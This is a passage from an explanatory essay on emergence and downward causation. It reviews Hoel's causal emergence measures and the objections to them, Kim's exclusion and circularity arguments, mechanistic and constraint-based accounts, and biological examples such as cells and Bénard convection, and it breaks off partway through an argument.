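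All of that gain comes from removing noise. Aaronson's *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* takes an example from Hoel's work in which the gain comes from removing overlap. States 1 to 7 of an eight-state system all lead to state 1, and state 8 stays put. Nothing here is random, but if you see the system in state 1, you learn very little about where it started. EI is about 0.54 bits, and it rises to 1 bit if you group the first seven states together.

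Grouping states can also lower EI. If each of four states led with certainty to a different next state, EI would be 2 bits, but a description with only two states can have an EI of at most 1 bit.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares causal emergence to sending messages over a noisy line. Engineers can protect a message by using signals that are likely to stay distinguishable despite the noise, and a good coarse description likewise ignores the differences that noise would blur. His later work gives the example of a signal arriving at a neuron. The signal cannot determine exactly which ions will cross the membrane, because ions move partly at random, but it may reliably make the neuron fire. If the same is true of the woman's brain, her thirst could predict her reaching more reliably than one exact firing pattern predicts the next.

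None of this conflicts with the causal closure of physics. As the 2013 paper acknowledges, the fine-level mechanisms in its examples completely specify the coarse-level ones. The table for states 1 to 4 is enough to work out everything A and B will do, and no state moves in a way the table does not allow. Hoel has written that causal emergence is neither strong nor weak, but because it respects closure, it fits the usual definition of weak emergence.

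### Does the gain come from the system or the measure?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks the result is a "normalization issue". Setting the four fine states equally often puts the system in group A three-quarters of the time, but setting A and B equally often puts it there half the time. The two scores therefore come from different experiments, and the coarse description loses its advantage if both levels are scored from the same experiment.

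| How often the system starts in A | Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ at both levels | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ½ at both levels | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| ¾ for the fine level, ½ for the coarse level (Hoel's method) | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

This result holds beyond the example. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reconciling emergences* that if both levels use matching probabilities, a theorem called the data processing inequality prevents the coarse description from carrying more information than the fine one. Aaronson explains that you can always work out the group from the exact state, but not the reverse.

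Hoel anticipated part of this objection in his 2016 paper, suggesting that a system's natural surroundings might happen to supply inputs that are evenly spread at the coarse level. Aaronson replies that they might equally well supply many other distributions. Hoel has since argued, more convincingly, that matching the probabilities would make ordinary experiments absurd. To test whether a switch controls a light, you put it up and down equally often, without weighting each position by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to use equal probabilities when testing the switch, but a much weaker reason to compare the result with the score from a different experiment on the atoms and conclude that the switch has more causal power.

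Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object that the equal-probability distribution does not come from the system being studied. One of the journal's referees saw nothing wrong with the choice, but thought it limited the theory to questions about what a mechanism could do rather than what a system actually does.

Eberhardt and Lee's other objections concern the grouping. To put a system in group A, an experimenter has to put it in a particular state within A, and if the states in A have different effects, "set it to A" is an ambiguous instruction. Total cholesterol has the same problem. Hoel's method averages over the states in the group, which produces a definite number but is arbitrary.

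Averaging can also give inconsistent predictions. Suppose that state 1 leads to state 3, state 2 leads to itself, and state 3 leads to state 1. If you group states 1 and 2 and average their effects, the group leads to itself half the time and to state 3 half the time. On this description, a system that starts in the group has a ¾ chance of being there after two steps. On the fine description, it is certain to be there, because state 1 returns to itself through state 3 and state 2 never changes. Neither difficulty affects the four-state example, where states 1, 2 and 3 have identical effects, but both matter for a brain, where two realizers of thirst are unlikely to have exactly the same effects.

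Dewhurst (2020) argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that effective information measures causal explanation rather than causal power, because it shows how reliably an intervention predicts what follows. As with thirst and its realizer, nobody can change the coarse state alone, so a causal process at the fine level always accompanies the one at the coarse level. Grouping a system's states changes nothing in the system. Dewhurst still thinks the groupings can be what Daniel Dennett called "real patterns", regularities that allow a more efficient description and exist whether or not anyone notices them.

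His argument will convince anyone who, like Kim, thinks that a cause must produce its effect, but it matters less to a non-reductive physicalist who thinks that an effect need only depend on its cause. Even so, Aaronson's calculation shows that such a philosopher can't use effective information as a neutral way to prove that the higher level is stronger.

### Hoel's revised theory

To answer the objection that causal emergence is a quirk of one measure, Comolatti and Hoel tested a dozen measures proposed by philosophers, psychologists and others. Their model had 16 fine-grained states in two groups of eight, and the system always jumped from one group to the other. Every measure gave a higher value at the coarse level in at least some cases, and this happened with several ways of choosing the probabilities. The test shows that the effect is not peculiar to effective information, but it provides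 little evidence of how common the effect is in nature, because the model's coarse level is perfectly deterministic by design.

They argue that the measures agree because all of them combine two quantities, sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when something other than c occurs. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026) bases a revised theory, first released in 2025, on these quantities. The theory measures causal strength as sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, or as determinism minus degeneracy, which is the old formula without log₂ n.

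Dropping that factor makes causal emergence easier to find. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the original theory. On the revised measure, the fine description scores ⅓ and the coarse one 1.

Under the revised theory, more than one level can also contribute causally. Hoel merges a system's states a few at a time and records how much each merger adds to the score. In one eight-state system, the score rises from 0.66 to its maximum of 1, after which further merging adds nothing. He then calculates how evenly the gains are spread over the different scales, and calls the result emergent complexity. It is 1.67 bits for a system organised mainly at one large scale and 2.56 bits for a similar system with structure at intermediate scales. In the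 original theory, the single best scale in effect excluded the others, which reversed Kim's exclusion argument. In the new version, coarse levels add to the causal contribution of the fine level without replacing it.

Hoel still recommends equal probabilities, but says that causal emergence no longer depends on them. The four-state example supports this. If the system starts in A three-quarters of the time at both levels, the fine description scores about 0.41 and the coarse one about 0.81. Both carry 0.81 bits of information, but the revised measure divides this by the most that each description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. A reductionist can object that the coarse description scores higher only because predicting a group is easier than predicting an exact state. Hoel can reply that a strong causal connection simply is one that leaves little uncertainty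 about cause and effect. That is a reasonable use of "strong", but it doesn't imply that the coarse level causes anything that the fine level doesn't.

Hoel now discards groupings whose behaviour over time is inconsistent with the fine description, which partly answers Eberhardt and Lee. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that also requires coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. This stops a description from scoring well by omitting almost everything about the system.

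Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if the fine level contains no randomness and no two of its states lead to the same outcome, because its score is then already perfect. Classical mechanics describes a closed system in this way. Hoel answers that physics is unfinished, and that only a model of the whole universe would be closed in the required sense. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he adds that such a model would contain no causation, because nobody could intervene on it from outside.

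A problem with this reply is that if the universe is deterministic in this way, the noise in a model of the woman's brain comes from whatever the model leaves out, and the advantage of the coarse level depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. But reductionists who say that the real causes are all in the complete microscopic description need a notion of causation that applies to the universe as a whole, and Loewer's doubts about production suggest that this is hard to find.

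### A statistical definition of downward causation

Rosas and colleagues compare a whole with its individual parts, rather than a coarse description with a fine one. For example, three lamps might each be on or off at random. At the next step, lamp 1 is on if an even number of lamps were on and off otherwise, while the other two are again set at random. You can predict lamp 1 exactly if you know whether the total was even, but knowing the state of any one lamp doesn't help.

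Rosas and colleagues say that a feature of the whole exerts downward causation if it carries information about the later state of a part that no part carries alone. A stricter version requires that no group of k parts carries it either. In the example, even knowing the states of two lamps does not help you predict lamp 1, so the feature also passes for k = 2. The feature must also supervene on the parts. They define this statistically to mean that once you know the state of every part, knowing the feature does not improve your predictions.

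They distinguish downward causation from what they call causal decoupling, in which a feature of the whole predicts its own future or that of another collective feature. For example, an even number of lit lamps might tend to be followed by another even number, while each lamp on its own looks random. The evenness then persists without predicting what any particular lamp will do.

These definitions are consistent with physicalism, and they are not circular, because the effect comes later than the cause. They show that a feature can depend entirely on the parts and still predict something that no single part predicts. But reductionists say that all the parts, together with their arrangement and interactions, are enough to explain behaviour, and the definition of supervenience implies this. They never claimed that one neuron at a time could explain it. An electrician could build the lamp system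 from ordinary wires and switches, and explain lamp 1 by tracing the circuit.

The result also depends on how one divides the system into parts. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that a system may show emergence under one division but not another.

### Tests on data

Calculating these quantities exactly is impractical for large systems, so Rosas and colleagues use a simpler test. They take the information that a feature V carries about its own future and subtract the information that each part Xⱼ carries about that future:

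Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V later)

If Ψ is above zero, V is emergent by their definition. If it is below zero, the test is inconclusive, because the subtraction counts information more than once when several parts share it.

They first applied it to the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Some patterns of cells hold together and move like particles. The researchers made two such patterns collide in a grid of 225 cells and ran the simulation for 1,000 steps. The types of pattern present at the start predicted the types present at the end better than the individual cells did, with Ψ = 0.58. The Game of Life is deterministic and its rules involve only cells and their neighbours, so a positive Ψ cannot be evidence against reduction to simple local laws.

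Their test on a living brain used recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of a macaque's cortex while the monkey reached for things. They trained a program to estimate the monkey's right wrist position from the electrodes, and used this estimate as V. Ψ was 1.275 over an interval of 8 milliseconds and stayed positive for intervals of up to about 200 milliseconds. When they shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the program, Ψ was significantly lower, so the smoothness of brain signals alone did not produce the result.

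The experiment somewhat supports the idea that information about a movement is spread over the cortex in a way that no single electrode captures. But the parts in this test are electrodes rather than neurons, and electrodes pick up only some of the relevant activity. V also provided little information about the later signal at any single electrode, at most 0.049. Rosas and colleagues take this as a sign of causal decoupling, in which the collective pattern mostly predicts its own future and has little bearing on individual parts.

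Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution and emergence*, also applied Hoel's measure to maps of protein interactions in more than 1,800 species, covering over eight million interactions. They generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. These maps record which proteins can interact, and the researchers had to convert them into systems with transition probabilities before calculating the measure. The comparison therefore describes how these networks are organised, but does not establish whether a cell as a whole changes what its proteins do.

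## Can a whole act on the parts that compose it?

Measures of causal emergence compare descriptions of a system, so they don't show whether an organised whole, such as a cell, acts on the proteins inside it. Early in the debate, Roger Sperry's example of a wheel rolling downhill and Donald Campbell's example of a termite's jaw made downward causation an attractive idea. Writers often mention the two together, but the examples support different claims.

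### Sperry's wheel

Sperry (1980), in *Mind-Brain Interaction*, recalls that while preparing a lecture on brain evolution in 1964, he reached what he found an awkward conclusion, that mental states must control the electrical activity of the brain that produces them. He compared this to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its atoms and molecules along. The properties of the whole wheel determine where each of them goes, whatever an individual atom might otherwise have done. He thought that, in much the same way, a train of thought determines when particular neurons fire. The neurons also collectively determine the thought, so on his view control runs in both directions.

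An atom on the rim of a wheel rolling down a slope without slipping traces a row of arches. It comes to rest for an instant each time it touches the ground, and at the top of each arch it moves at twice the speed of the wheel's centre. A similar atom in a block sliding down the same slope would travel in a straight line. To explain the arches, you have to mention that the atom is part of something round that rolls, because nothing about the atom alone accounts for them.

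A physicist who knew the position of every atom in the wheel could work out the same arches from gravity, contact with the ground and the forces between neighbouring atoms. That calculation already includes the roundness, as the arrangement of the atoms, so the roundness need not be an extra cause.

Sperry insisted that mental states do not violate the laws of physiology, but he denied that a purely neurophysiological account of the brain could be complete. He used a television set to explain how both could be true. Someone who knows all about electronics can build and repair the set but cannot explain why Mary struck John on channel 4. Yet the programme determines how electrons move towards the screen. This is a fair point about explanation, but the programme enters the set from outside as a signal, and the electronics and the signal together determine every dot on the screen. Sperry acknowledged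 that one can trace a programme back to a studio, whereas the brain largely programmes itself. That difference weakens his case, because a complete account of the neurons would then include whatever does the programming.

### Campbell's termite

Campbell (1974), in *Downward Causation in Hierarchically Organized Biological Systems*, discussed the jaws of worker termites and ants. As the website Counterbalance retells the example, an engineer limited to the same materials could hardly design a better tool for gnawing wood or carrying seeds. A biochemist can explain the jaw in terms of its parts, since the insect's genes carry instructions for making the proteins that compose it. But this does not explain why the termite has that DNA rather than another sequence.

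Campbell's answer was natural selection. DNA varies blindly, and colonies whose workers have effective jaws leave more descendants, so the sequences that produce such jaws become common. In his words, the laws of the selective system "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances".

The jaws of earlier termites affected which DNA survived, and that DNA later shaped the proteins of other termites. The cause and the effect belong to different insects, often many generations apart, so no jaw acts on its own proteins and the causation isn't circular. There is also a good case that the higher-level property, how well a jaw cuts, made the difference, since a jaw that cut equally well but was made of slightly different proteins would probably have spread too.

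A reductionist can reply that every bite, meal and copying of a DNA molecule had a sufficient physical cause. This is the exclusion argument again, and the same answers apply as for thirst. The termite is a good example of how events in the lives of whole organisms affect which molecules exist later, but it doesn't support the idea that a whole acts on its current parts.

The Principia Cybernetica entry *Downward Causation* gives a social example. When people use rival systems of measurement, authoritative sources may use one slightly more often. Once it becomes the standard, everybody is supposed to follow it, so the society determines how its members measure things. This too takes time, and each newcomer learns the standard from particular people and books.

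### The circularity argument

Kim calls the causation in Sperry's example reflexive because the whole acts on its own parts. He has no objection to a whole acting on things that are not its parts, as when a falling vase scatters molecules of air and pavement.

To examine the reflexive kind, he takes another of Sperry's images, an eddy that carries drops of water round with it. An eddy is just water molecules moving in a certain pattern. Suppose that one of these molecules is moving west at noon, and that the circling of the eddy at noon is supposed to be what makes it do so. Kim's argument then runs as follows:

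1. If the eddy makes the molecule acquire its westward motion at noon, the molecule does not already have that motion.
2. The eddy circles at noon because of how its molecules are moving at noon, and this molecule's westward motion is part of that.
3. So, without that motion, the basis for the eddy's circling is missing.
4. A thing can use the power that a property gives it only if it already has the property.
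5. So the eddy cannot use its circling to make the molecule move west.

Kim calls step 4 the causal-power actuality principle. He admits that someone could reject it and accept causal circles, but he finds it plausible that a property has to be there before it can do anything.

One could object to step 2 because an eddy would survive the loss of a single molecule: the other molecules are enough to make an eddy, and they do push this one around. But then the cause is the rest of the eddy, which does not include the molecule. No reductionist would deny that a group of molecules can act on a molecule next to it.

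Alwyn Scott, who studied nonlinear systems, objected that Kim treats a changing situation as if it were frozen. An eddy does not appear all at once. It grows from a tiny disturbance until opposing influences balance. If x is the state of the parts and P is the emergent property, one can describe this growth with two equations:

dx/dt = F(x, P)  
dP/dt = G(x, P)

Each quantity affects how fast the other changes, until both settle at values where F and G are zero. The equations describe feedback well and show that mutual influence need not be absurd. But they relate the state at one moment to changes over the next, so they do not support causation within a single moment. And if P supervenes on x, then P = g(x) for some function g. Substituting this into the top equation gives dx/dt = F(x, g(x)), which predicts everything the parts will do from their state alone.

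### Wholes that affect their parts later

Kim accepts that a whole can affect its own parts after a delay. In his example, someone walks to the kitchen for a drink, and ten seconds later all their limbs and organs are in the kitchen too. Similarly, a person who falls off a ladder may break an arm. To show why such cases are not circular, he divides objects into stages. The cause is the whole at time t, and the effect is a change in one part at a slightly later time, t + Δt. The earlier stage of the whole does not contain the later stage of the part, so nothing causes itself.

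Kim also finds these cases unremarkable. One of Sperry's examples is a flying bird, whose cells go wherever the bird goes. Suppose the bird consists of a head, a torso, two wings and a tail. Its flight past a tree explains why its tail is beyond the tree a moment later, but that flight already includes the tail's movement past the tree. Kim adds that emergentists such as C. Lloyd Morgan would not count this as emergent causation, since the bird and its tail have the same kind of property, motion.

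Emergentists want an example in which the cause is a property that no part has, such as pain or thirst. Kim then applies the exclusion argument, because a thirsty woman's neural state at noon seems sufficient on its own to cause the changes in her neurons a few minutes later. Her thirst could be the cause if it reduced to that state, but Kim thinks it would then no longer be a higher-level property.

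As a fallback, Kim suggests treating levels as levels of description. "Her thirst quietened those neurons" would then describe a cause in psychological words and its effect in neural ones, although a neuroscientist could also describe the cause in neural words. He concedes that this saves downward *explanation* rather than downward causation, but thinks it may be enough. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, replies that downward causation over time is unproblematic even for properties that emerge from new powers in a system's parts.

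Kim has a strong case against same-moment causation, but his case against the delayed kind is only as strong as the exclusion principle.

### Three versions, and a return to Aristotle

Some philosophers think the difficulty comes from picturing downward causation as a push. *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation* (Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt, 2000) distinguishes three versions, and only the strong one involves a push.

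In the strong version of downward causation, a higher-level thing is a different kind of substance from the matter below it and causes changes in that matter, as a soul might move neurons. Emmeche and colleagues reject this version as incompatible with modern science.

In the medium version, the higher level supplies boundary conditions that limit the lower-level processes. The laws of vibrating strings allow waves of any length, but a guitar string fixed at both ends sounds only at certain pitches. Emmeche and colleagues suggest that thoughts might control neurons in a similar way. The comparison is incomplete, because the nut and bridge that fix a guitar string are separate objects, whereas a thought is supposed to consist of the neural activity it limits.

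In the weak version, the higher level is the form that the parts take on together. Emmeche and colleagues compare it to an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to evolve. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Gravity and the sides of the bowl are enough to explain its path without any pull from the bottom, so a reductionist can accept this version.

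The medium and weak versions draw on Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of cause. For a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze, the formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue, the efficient cause is the sculptor's work, and the final cause is the statue's purpose. Most modern discussions of causation are about efficient causes. If a whole is a formal cause of what its parts do, it need not push them or pass energy down to them.

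Robert Van Gulick's idea of selective activation suggests how a whole could act on its parts. A part has many causal powers, but only some are active in any given situation, and the pattern it belongs to affects which. A sodium ion can stay dissolved in seawater, join a salt crystal or carry charge into a neuron. The ion and the laws that govern it are the same in each case. Van Gulick adds that a pattern can outlast its parts, as a hurricane does when air flows through it, and can help to preserve itself by selectively activating their powers.

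A critic can ask what does the selecting. If it is the electric field around the ion, the explanation is ordinary physics, because nearby charges produce that field. If it is something non-physical, the proposal is no longer physicalist. The best answer is that form is the organisation of the physical ingredients, not a further ingredient. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, hold that a property of a whole has the same causal powers as its parts *in their configuration*, but not as the parts taken separately. This is plausible, but few reductionists would disagree.

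Others have given up the word "causation". El-Hani and Queiroz prefer "downward determination" for the limits on a component's behaviour that come from belonging to a certain kind of system. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson had used "reconstitutive downward causation" to describe how institutions reshape the people who live under them, but in *Downward Causation* (Hodgson, 2011) he reports that he and a co-author now find the word "causation" in that phrase misleading. The change of wording avoids Kim's circle, because determination does not require one event to bring about another. But it also weakens the claim, since most people who believe in mental causation think that thoughts bring things about.

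### Craver and Bechtel's analysis

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, think that scientists who speak of top-down causation are usually describing something real, but that no cause crosses from one level to another. On their account, one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. Light-sensitive rod cells are at a lower level than the eye because they help it turn light into nerve signals. Size alone does not determine level. A virus that kills a general is much smaller than she is, but it is not a working part of her, so its effect on her does not cross levels.

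Their objections to causation between these levels go beyond the circularity Kim identified. Most theories of causation require a cause and its effect to be separate, but a whole overlaps with its parts. As David Lewis put it, speaking a whole sentence does not cause you to speak its first half. Causation between levels also conflicts with theories on which a cause must pass something, such as energy, to its effect, because any energy a part has already belongs to the whole.

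Causation also usually runs one way. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but changing the shadow does not move the sun. Neuroscientists, however, can damage a brain region and see a person's memory get worse, or give the person a memory task and see the region become more active. Craver and Bechtel argue that the dependence runs both ways because the region's activity is *part of* remembering. They do not consider any of these objections decisive.

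They propose to split every apparent case of top-down causation into ordinary causation within a level and a part-whole relation between levels. They call the result a mechanistically mediated effect. In one of their examples, Hal starts a game of tennis, and his muscle cells soon begin to use more glucose. It seems natural to say that the tennis changed what his cells were doing. The analysis proceeds in steps:

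1. Hal's playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals reaching his muscles. This is a part-whole relation, and nothing has caused anything yet.
2. The signals cause his muscle cells to break down ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. This leaves more of a related molecule, ADP.
3. ADP accepts phosphate from a compound near the end of the chain of reactions that breaks down glucose.
4. This allows earlier reactions in the chain to proceed, and more glucose enters it.

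Steps 2 to 4 describe ordinary causation among Hal's components. Step 1, where the explanation appears to jump from a tennis player to his molecules, only describes what playing tennis consists of. Together, the steps explain why his cells used more glucose without appealing to any separate influence of the match on the molecules.

In the simplest cases, they say, the whole carries its parts along with it. When a vendor pushes a cart full of hot dogs to a street corner, he moves the hot dogs by moving the cart, so moving them is not a separate task. The wheel's atoms are similar, although an account of their exact paths must also include the forces that hold the wheel together.

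Craver and Bechtel assume from the start that higher-level causes exist, so their analysis is not an argument for reductionism. They can accept that Hal's playing tired his opponent and that the woman's thirst made her drink. Her drinking consists partly of swallowing, and swallowing the water changes the activity of her neurons through ordinary bodily processes. A non-reductive physicalist who accepts this account has to give up only the direct influence of a whole on its parts. But the analysis does not answer Kim's charge that the thirst is redundant, because it assumes that thirst is a cause.

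### Does the analysis leave something out?

Some of the replies accept the basic division but find the account of the part-whole side inadequate. In *Mechanisms and Downward Causation*, Max Kistler agrees that apparent causation between levels has a causal and a non-causal component, but he argues that the account must change to fit downward cases. In his book *The Material Mind*, he argues that one event causes another only if it transmits some amount of a conserved quantity such as energy. But he thinks a property of the cause is responsible for a property of the effect if a law connects the two. Such a law can have exceptions and can concern whole systems, which is how he explains what whole-system properties contribute.

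This combines the two notions of causation that divided Kim from the defenders of difference-making. Suppose a radio station broadcasts to two towns equally far away in opposite directions. If the signal had not reached one town, it would not have reached the other, but neither arrival causes the other, since nothing passes between the towns. In the woman's case, energy does pass from her brain to her arm, and a rough law connects thirst with reaching for water, so her thirst would be responsible for her reaching. Kim would ask what this law adds if laws about neurons already cover the same movement. Kistler answers that properties of the whole system complement those of its parts, but this helps only someone who already doubts the exclusion principle.

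Bechtel later noted that the 2007 account did not specify when a set of things makes up a higher-level mechanism. *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics* (Bechtel, 2017) addresses this with network diagrams, in which a mechanism is a module whose members have many connections with one another. Researchers can use these diagrams to identify wholes and to explain why a closely connected group can behave in complicated ways. The causal relations in the account still hold within levels.

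Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends downward causation outright. On his interventionist account, one variable causes another if changing the first would change the second, whatever their levels. Physiologists can set the voltage across a neuron's membrane and observe that individual channels open in response. The voltage depends on huge numbers of ions, and each channel is one large molecule, so "downward" is a reasonable word for the relation. Craver and Bechtel could answer that the voltage and the channel are separate components of the neuron, so the causation stays within one level. The disagreement is then largely about how to use "level". Neither position requires the voltage to act on the ions whose distribution produces it at that moment.

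The notion of a level is itself a difficulty for emergentists. Gozzano (2017) argues in *The Compatibility of Downward Causation and Emergence* that emergence requires levels to be independent of one another, while downward causation blurs the boundary between them. Craver and Bechtel make a related argument that if a strongly emergent property has no mechanistic explanation, it is not at a higher mechanistic level, and its effect on the brain would be ordinary causation between two distinct properties. Symons (2002), by contrast, answers Kim in *Emergence and Reflexive Downward Causation* by defining emergent properties by how structural relations change what the constituents can do.

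### A higher level that works by feedback

A proposal from the University of Tokyo tries to build the disputed relation into a working model. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, treat the higher level as a controller that adjusts its own lower-level base. Their model has four main elements:

- The lower level consists of the states of neurons and synapses.
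- Each higher-level item is a mathematical function that a network of neurons carries out. It depends entirely on the states of those neurons and synapses.
- An index sequence selects some of these functions and puts them in order, which produces an equation.
- A feedback mechanism measures how far the functions are from satisfying the equation and adjusts the neurons and synapses to reduce the error.

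A toy case shows how this works. Let one network add p to any number d, and let another multiply any number by q. Suppose that the index sequence selects the equation "adding then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying then adding". The error is:

q(d + p) − (qd + p) = p(q − 1)

If p is 2 and q is 3, the error is 4, and the feedback changes the networks until the error is zero. Now suppose the index sequence selects a different equation, "multiplying twice leaves the number unchanged". The error becomes q²d − d, so the feedback adjusts q towards 1 and leaves p alone. Changing the selected equation has therefore changed which neurons the system adjusts.

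Ohmura and Kuniyoshi express this with the operator ":=" from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which the left side takes its value from the right side and not the other way round. If you replace it with an ordinary equals sign, the model becomes a single set of equations for how the physical state changes, so it is consistent with physical determinism. They argue that such equations do not show what causes what, so the downward influence does not show up in them even though it has not been ruled out. They do not try to refute Kim, because in their view he considered only a single higher-level state fixed by its base, whereas their higher level contains several functions whose order is not determined by the functions themselves.

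The model shows that "the higher level controls its own base" can have a clear meaning if the control takes time. It is less clear that the whole does the controlling, because a separate neural circuit changes the index sequence, and feedback then passes the effect to the networks that carry out the functions. Craver and Bechtel could describe this as some components acting on others, and Kim could ask whether the index sequence causes anything that the state of that circuit does not already cause. Engineers build controllers of this kind without supposing that the machine as a whole acts on itself. The claim that a whole acts on its parts would be more convincing for a system whose parts produce and maintain the controller that regulates them.

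## Do organisms and machines constrain their own components?

A living cell makes the enzymes and membranes that regulate it, so it is a more plausible case of a whole acting on its own parts than an engineered controller is. Biologists who defend this idea usually hold that the cell *constrains* its components rather than pushing them. Whether this supports downward causation depends on what a constraint is.

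### What counts as a constraint?

In mechanics, a constraint limits the ways in which something can move. A ball in the air can move in three dimensions, but a ball rolling on a ramp can move in only two. Mossio and colleagues offer a definition that covers both ramps and organisms. A structure C constrains a process over a certain stretch of time if it meets two conditions:

1. Some properties of C stay the same throughout the process.
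2. Because of those properties, the process goes observably differently than it would without C.

Their main example is the network of blood vessels, which constrains the flow of oxygen through the body. The layout of the vessels does not change while the oxygen moves, and the vessels carry it close to every cell. Without them, oxygen would spread by diffusion, which takes a few seconds to move it a tenth of a millimetre through water but roughly a month to move it ten centimetres.

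Oxygen molecules could reach every cell at the right rate by chance without breaking any law of physics, but this is so unlikely that it never happens. Mossio and colleagues therefore think that a constraint usually makes an outcome reliable when it would otherwise almost never occur, rather than making new outcomes possible.

Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the timescale. An enzyme constrains a reaction because the reaction leaves it unchanged. Over days, the cell breaks the enzyme down and replaces it, so on that timescale the enzyme changes too.

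A blood vessel can be a cause, even though a sceptic might call it only a boundary condition. That term describes the vessel's role in a calculation, where scientists have to specify the position of its walls before they can solve the equations for blood flow. Surgeons can widen a blocked artery and see more blood reach the heart muscle, so the width of the artery passes Woodward's test. Constraints can pass stricter tests too. A fixed, frictionless ramp gives a ball no energy, because it pushes at right angles to the ball's path, but the push changes the ball's momentum. In both examples the constraint is a separate object from the thing it constrains, so Kim would have no reason to object.

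This separateness is central to Mossio and colleagues' answer to the exclusion argument. They call a vessel emergent because it has powers that other things lack, such as half of the vessel, the same molecules in a heap, or the oxygen flowing past. They don't require it to have more powers than its own molecules as arranged. They acknowledge that this standard makes every chemical bond emergent. Their argument shows that structures are causes, which reductive physicalists already accepted.

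### Work and constraints

The processes inside a cell rebuild the structures that channel them, whereas a ramp does not depend on the ball that rolls down it. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the cell's arrangement a cycle of work and constraint, and begins his explanation with an engine.

Hot gas released into the open air expands in every direction, and its energy spreads out. In a cylinder with a movable piston, it can expand in only one direction, so it drives the piston. Kauffman, Logan and colleagues (2006), in *Propagating Organization*, therefore define work as the constrained release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, meaning a few independent ways of moving. By this definition, work requires constraints, but making a constraint, such as the cylinder, typically takes work too.

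Cells do both jobs themselves. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal cells, are a good example:

1. Proteins use energy from food to pump protons across a membrane.
2. The membrane stops most of the protons from leaking back, so they return through another protein, which works like a turbine and produces ATP.
3. The cell spends the ATP on making more proteins and membranes.
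4. These channel the next release of energy.

The cycle needs energy from outside and some initial constraints, which each cell inherits from its parent. Some constraints form more easily. The physiologists Noble and Bourret (2026) point out in *The principles of systems biology* that lipids, the fatty molecules in membranes, assemble into closed bubbles when dropped into water.

Kauffman and colleagues describe boundary conditions such as the cylinder as "only partially causal". They add that physicists put these conditions into a problem "by hand", whereas in living things new ones arise as part of the process. Physicists do usually model an engine this way, but that does not show that physics leaves the cylinder out. A larger model could include the cylinder's atoms, which would constrain the gas through ordinary forces.

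Pushing the piston slowly inward raises the average energy of the gas molecules, as Ross McKenzie's review *Emergence* (2026) points out. The piston is not made of gas, so this is not a whole acting on its own parts, though it can resemble downward causation. A membrane is likewise not made of the protons it holds back. Kauffman's cycle explains how organisation can persist and grow, but his case against reductionism depends more on his arguments about evolution.

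### Closure of constraints

Mossio and colleagues think that organisms are distinguished by closure of constraints, which is unrelated to the causal closure of physics. A system has closure of constraints when each of its constraints can last only under conditions that another constraint helps to provide, and that other constraint in turn depends on the first.

In a bacterium, for example, the membrane limits diffusion, which keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, and the enzymes speed up the reactions that make lipids to replace worn parts of the membrane. Each therefore helps to keep the other in existence. Immanuel Kant similarly described an organism as a thing whose parts produce one another.

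A mere cycle does not have closure. In the water cycle, water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and returns through rivers. Each stage turns into the next, but the clouds do not channel the rain while staying unchanged themselves, and the rain does not maintain the clouds. The sun and the ground keep the cycle going from outside. A river does deepen its own bed, which then channels the river, so the contrast with organisms is not perfectly sharp. But a riverbed can last for thousands of years after the river dries up, whereas a bacterium's membrane soon decays once its enzymes stop working.

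Mossio and colleagues argue that closure is irreducible to the flow of matter and energy through an organism. If you listed only the reactions in a cell and left out constraints such as enzymes and membranes, the coordination of those reactions would look like an extremely unlikely coincidence. But a complete physical description would include the enzymes and membranes. Mossio and colleagues consider this possibility and reply that such a description would redescribe the constraints in other terms without reducing them. The difference between redescribing and reducing is small here, since reductive physicalists also think that biology redescribes physical facts.

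### Does a convection cell constrain its own molecules?

Closure does not settle whether a whole can act on its own parts. This question is easier to examine in Bénard cells, patterns of flow in a heated liquid, because they are much simpler than organisms.

If you heat a thin layer of liquid evenly from below, the heat at first passes upward by conduction and the liquid as a whole stays still. The warm liquid at the bottom is lighter than the liquid above it, but friction and heat loss damp any small upward movement. When the temperature difference between bottom and top passes a threshold, buoyancy overcomes this damping and the liquid organises itself into hexagonal cells. Billions of molecules circulate together in each cell, in the opposite direction to those in neighbouring cells.

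The philosopher Alicia Juarrero thinks that the cell then constrains its molecules. She writes that a captured molecule's behaviour "is contextually constrained by the global structure which it constitutes". Two molecules of the same kind in neighbouring cells can circulate in opposite directions, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. We can explain the difference by which cell each molecule belongs to, but not by anything about either molecule in isolation. The exact positions of the neighbouring molecules seem not to matter much, because a molecule would go round the same way if those positions were slightly different. By List and Menzies's test, the pattern of flow is therefore a good candidate for what makes the difference to the molecule's direction.

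Mossio and colleagues disagree. Their argument has four steps:

1. A Bénard cell is nothing more than its molecules in their actual arrangement and motion.
2. A full description of one molecule as a member of the cell already includes its relations to the other molecules.
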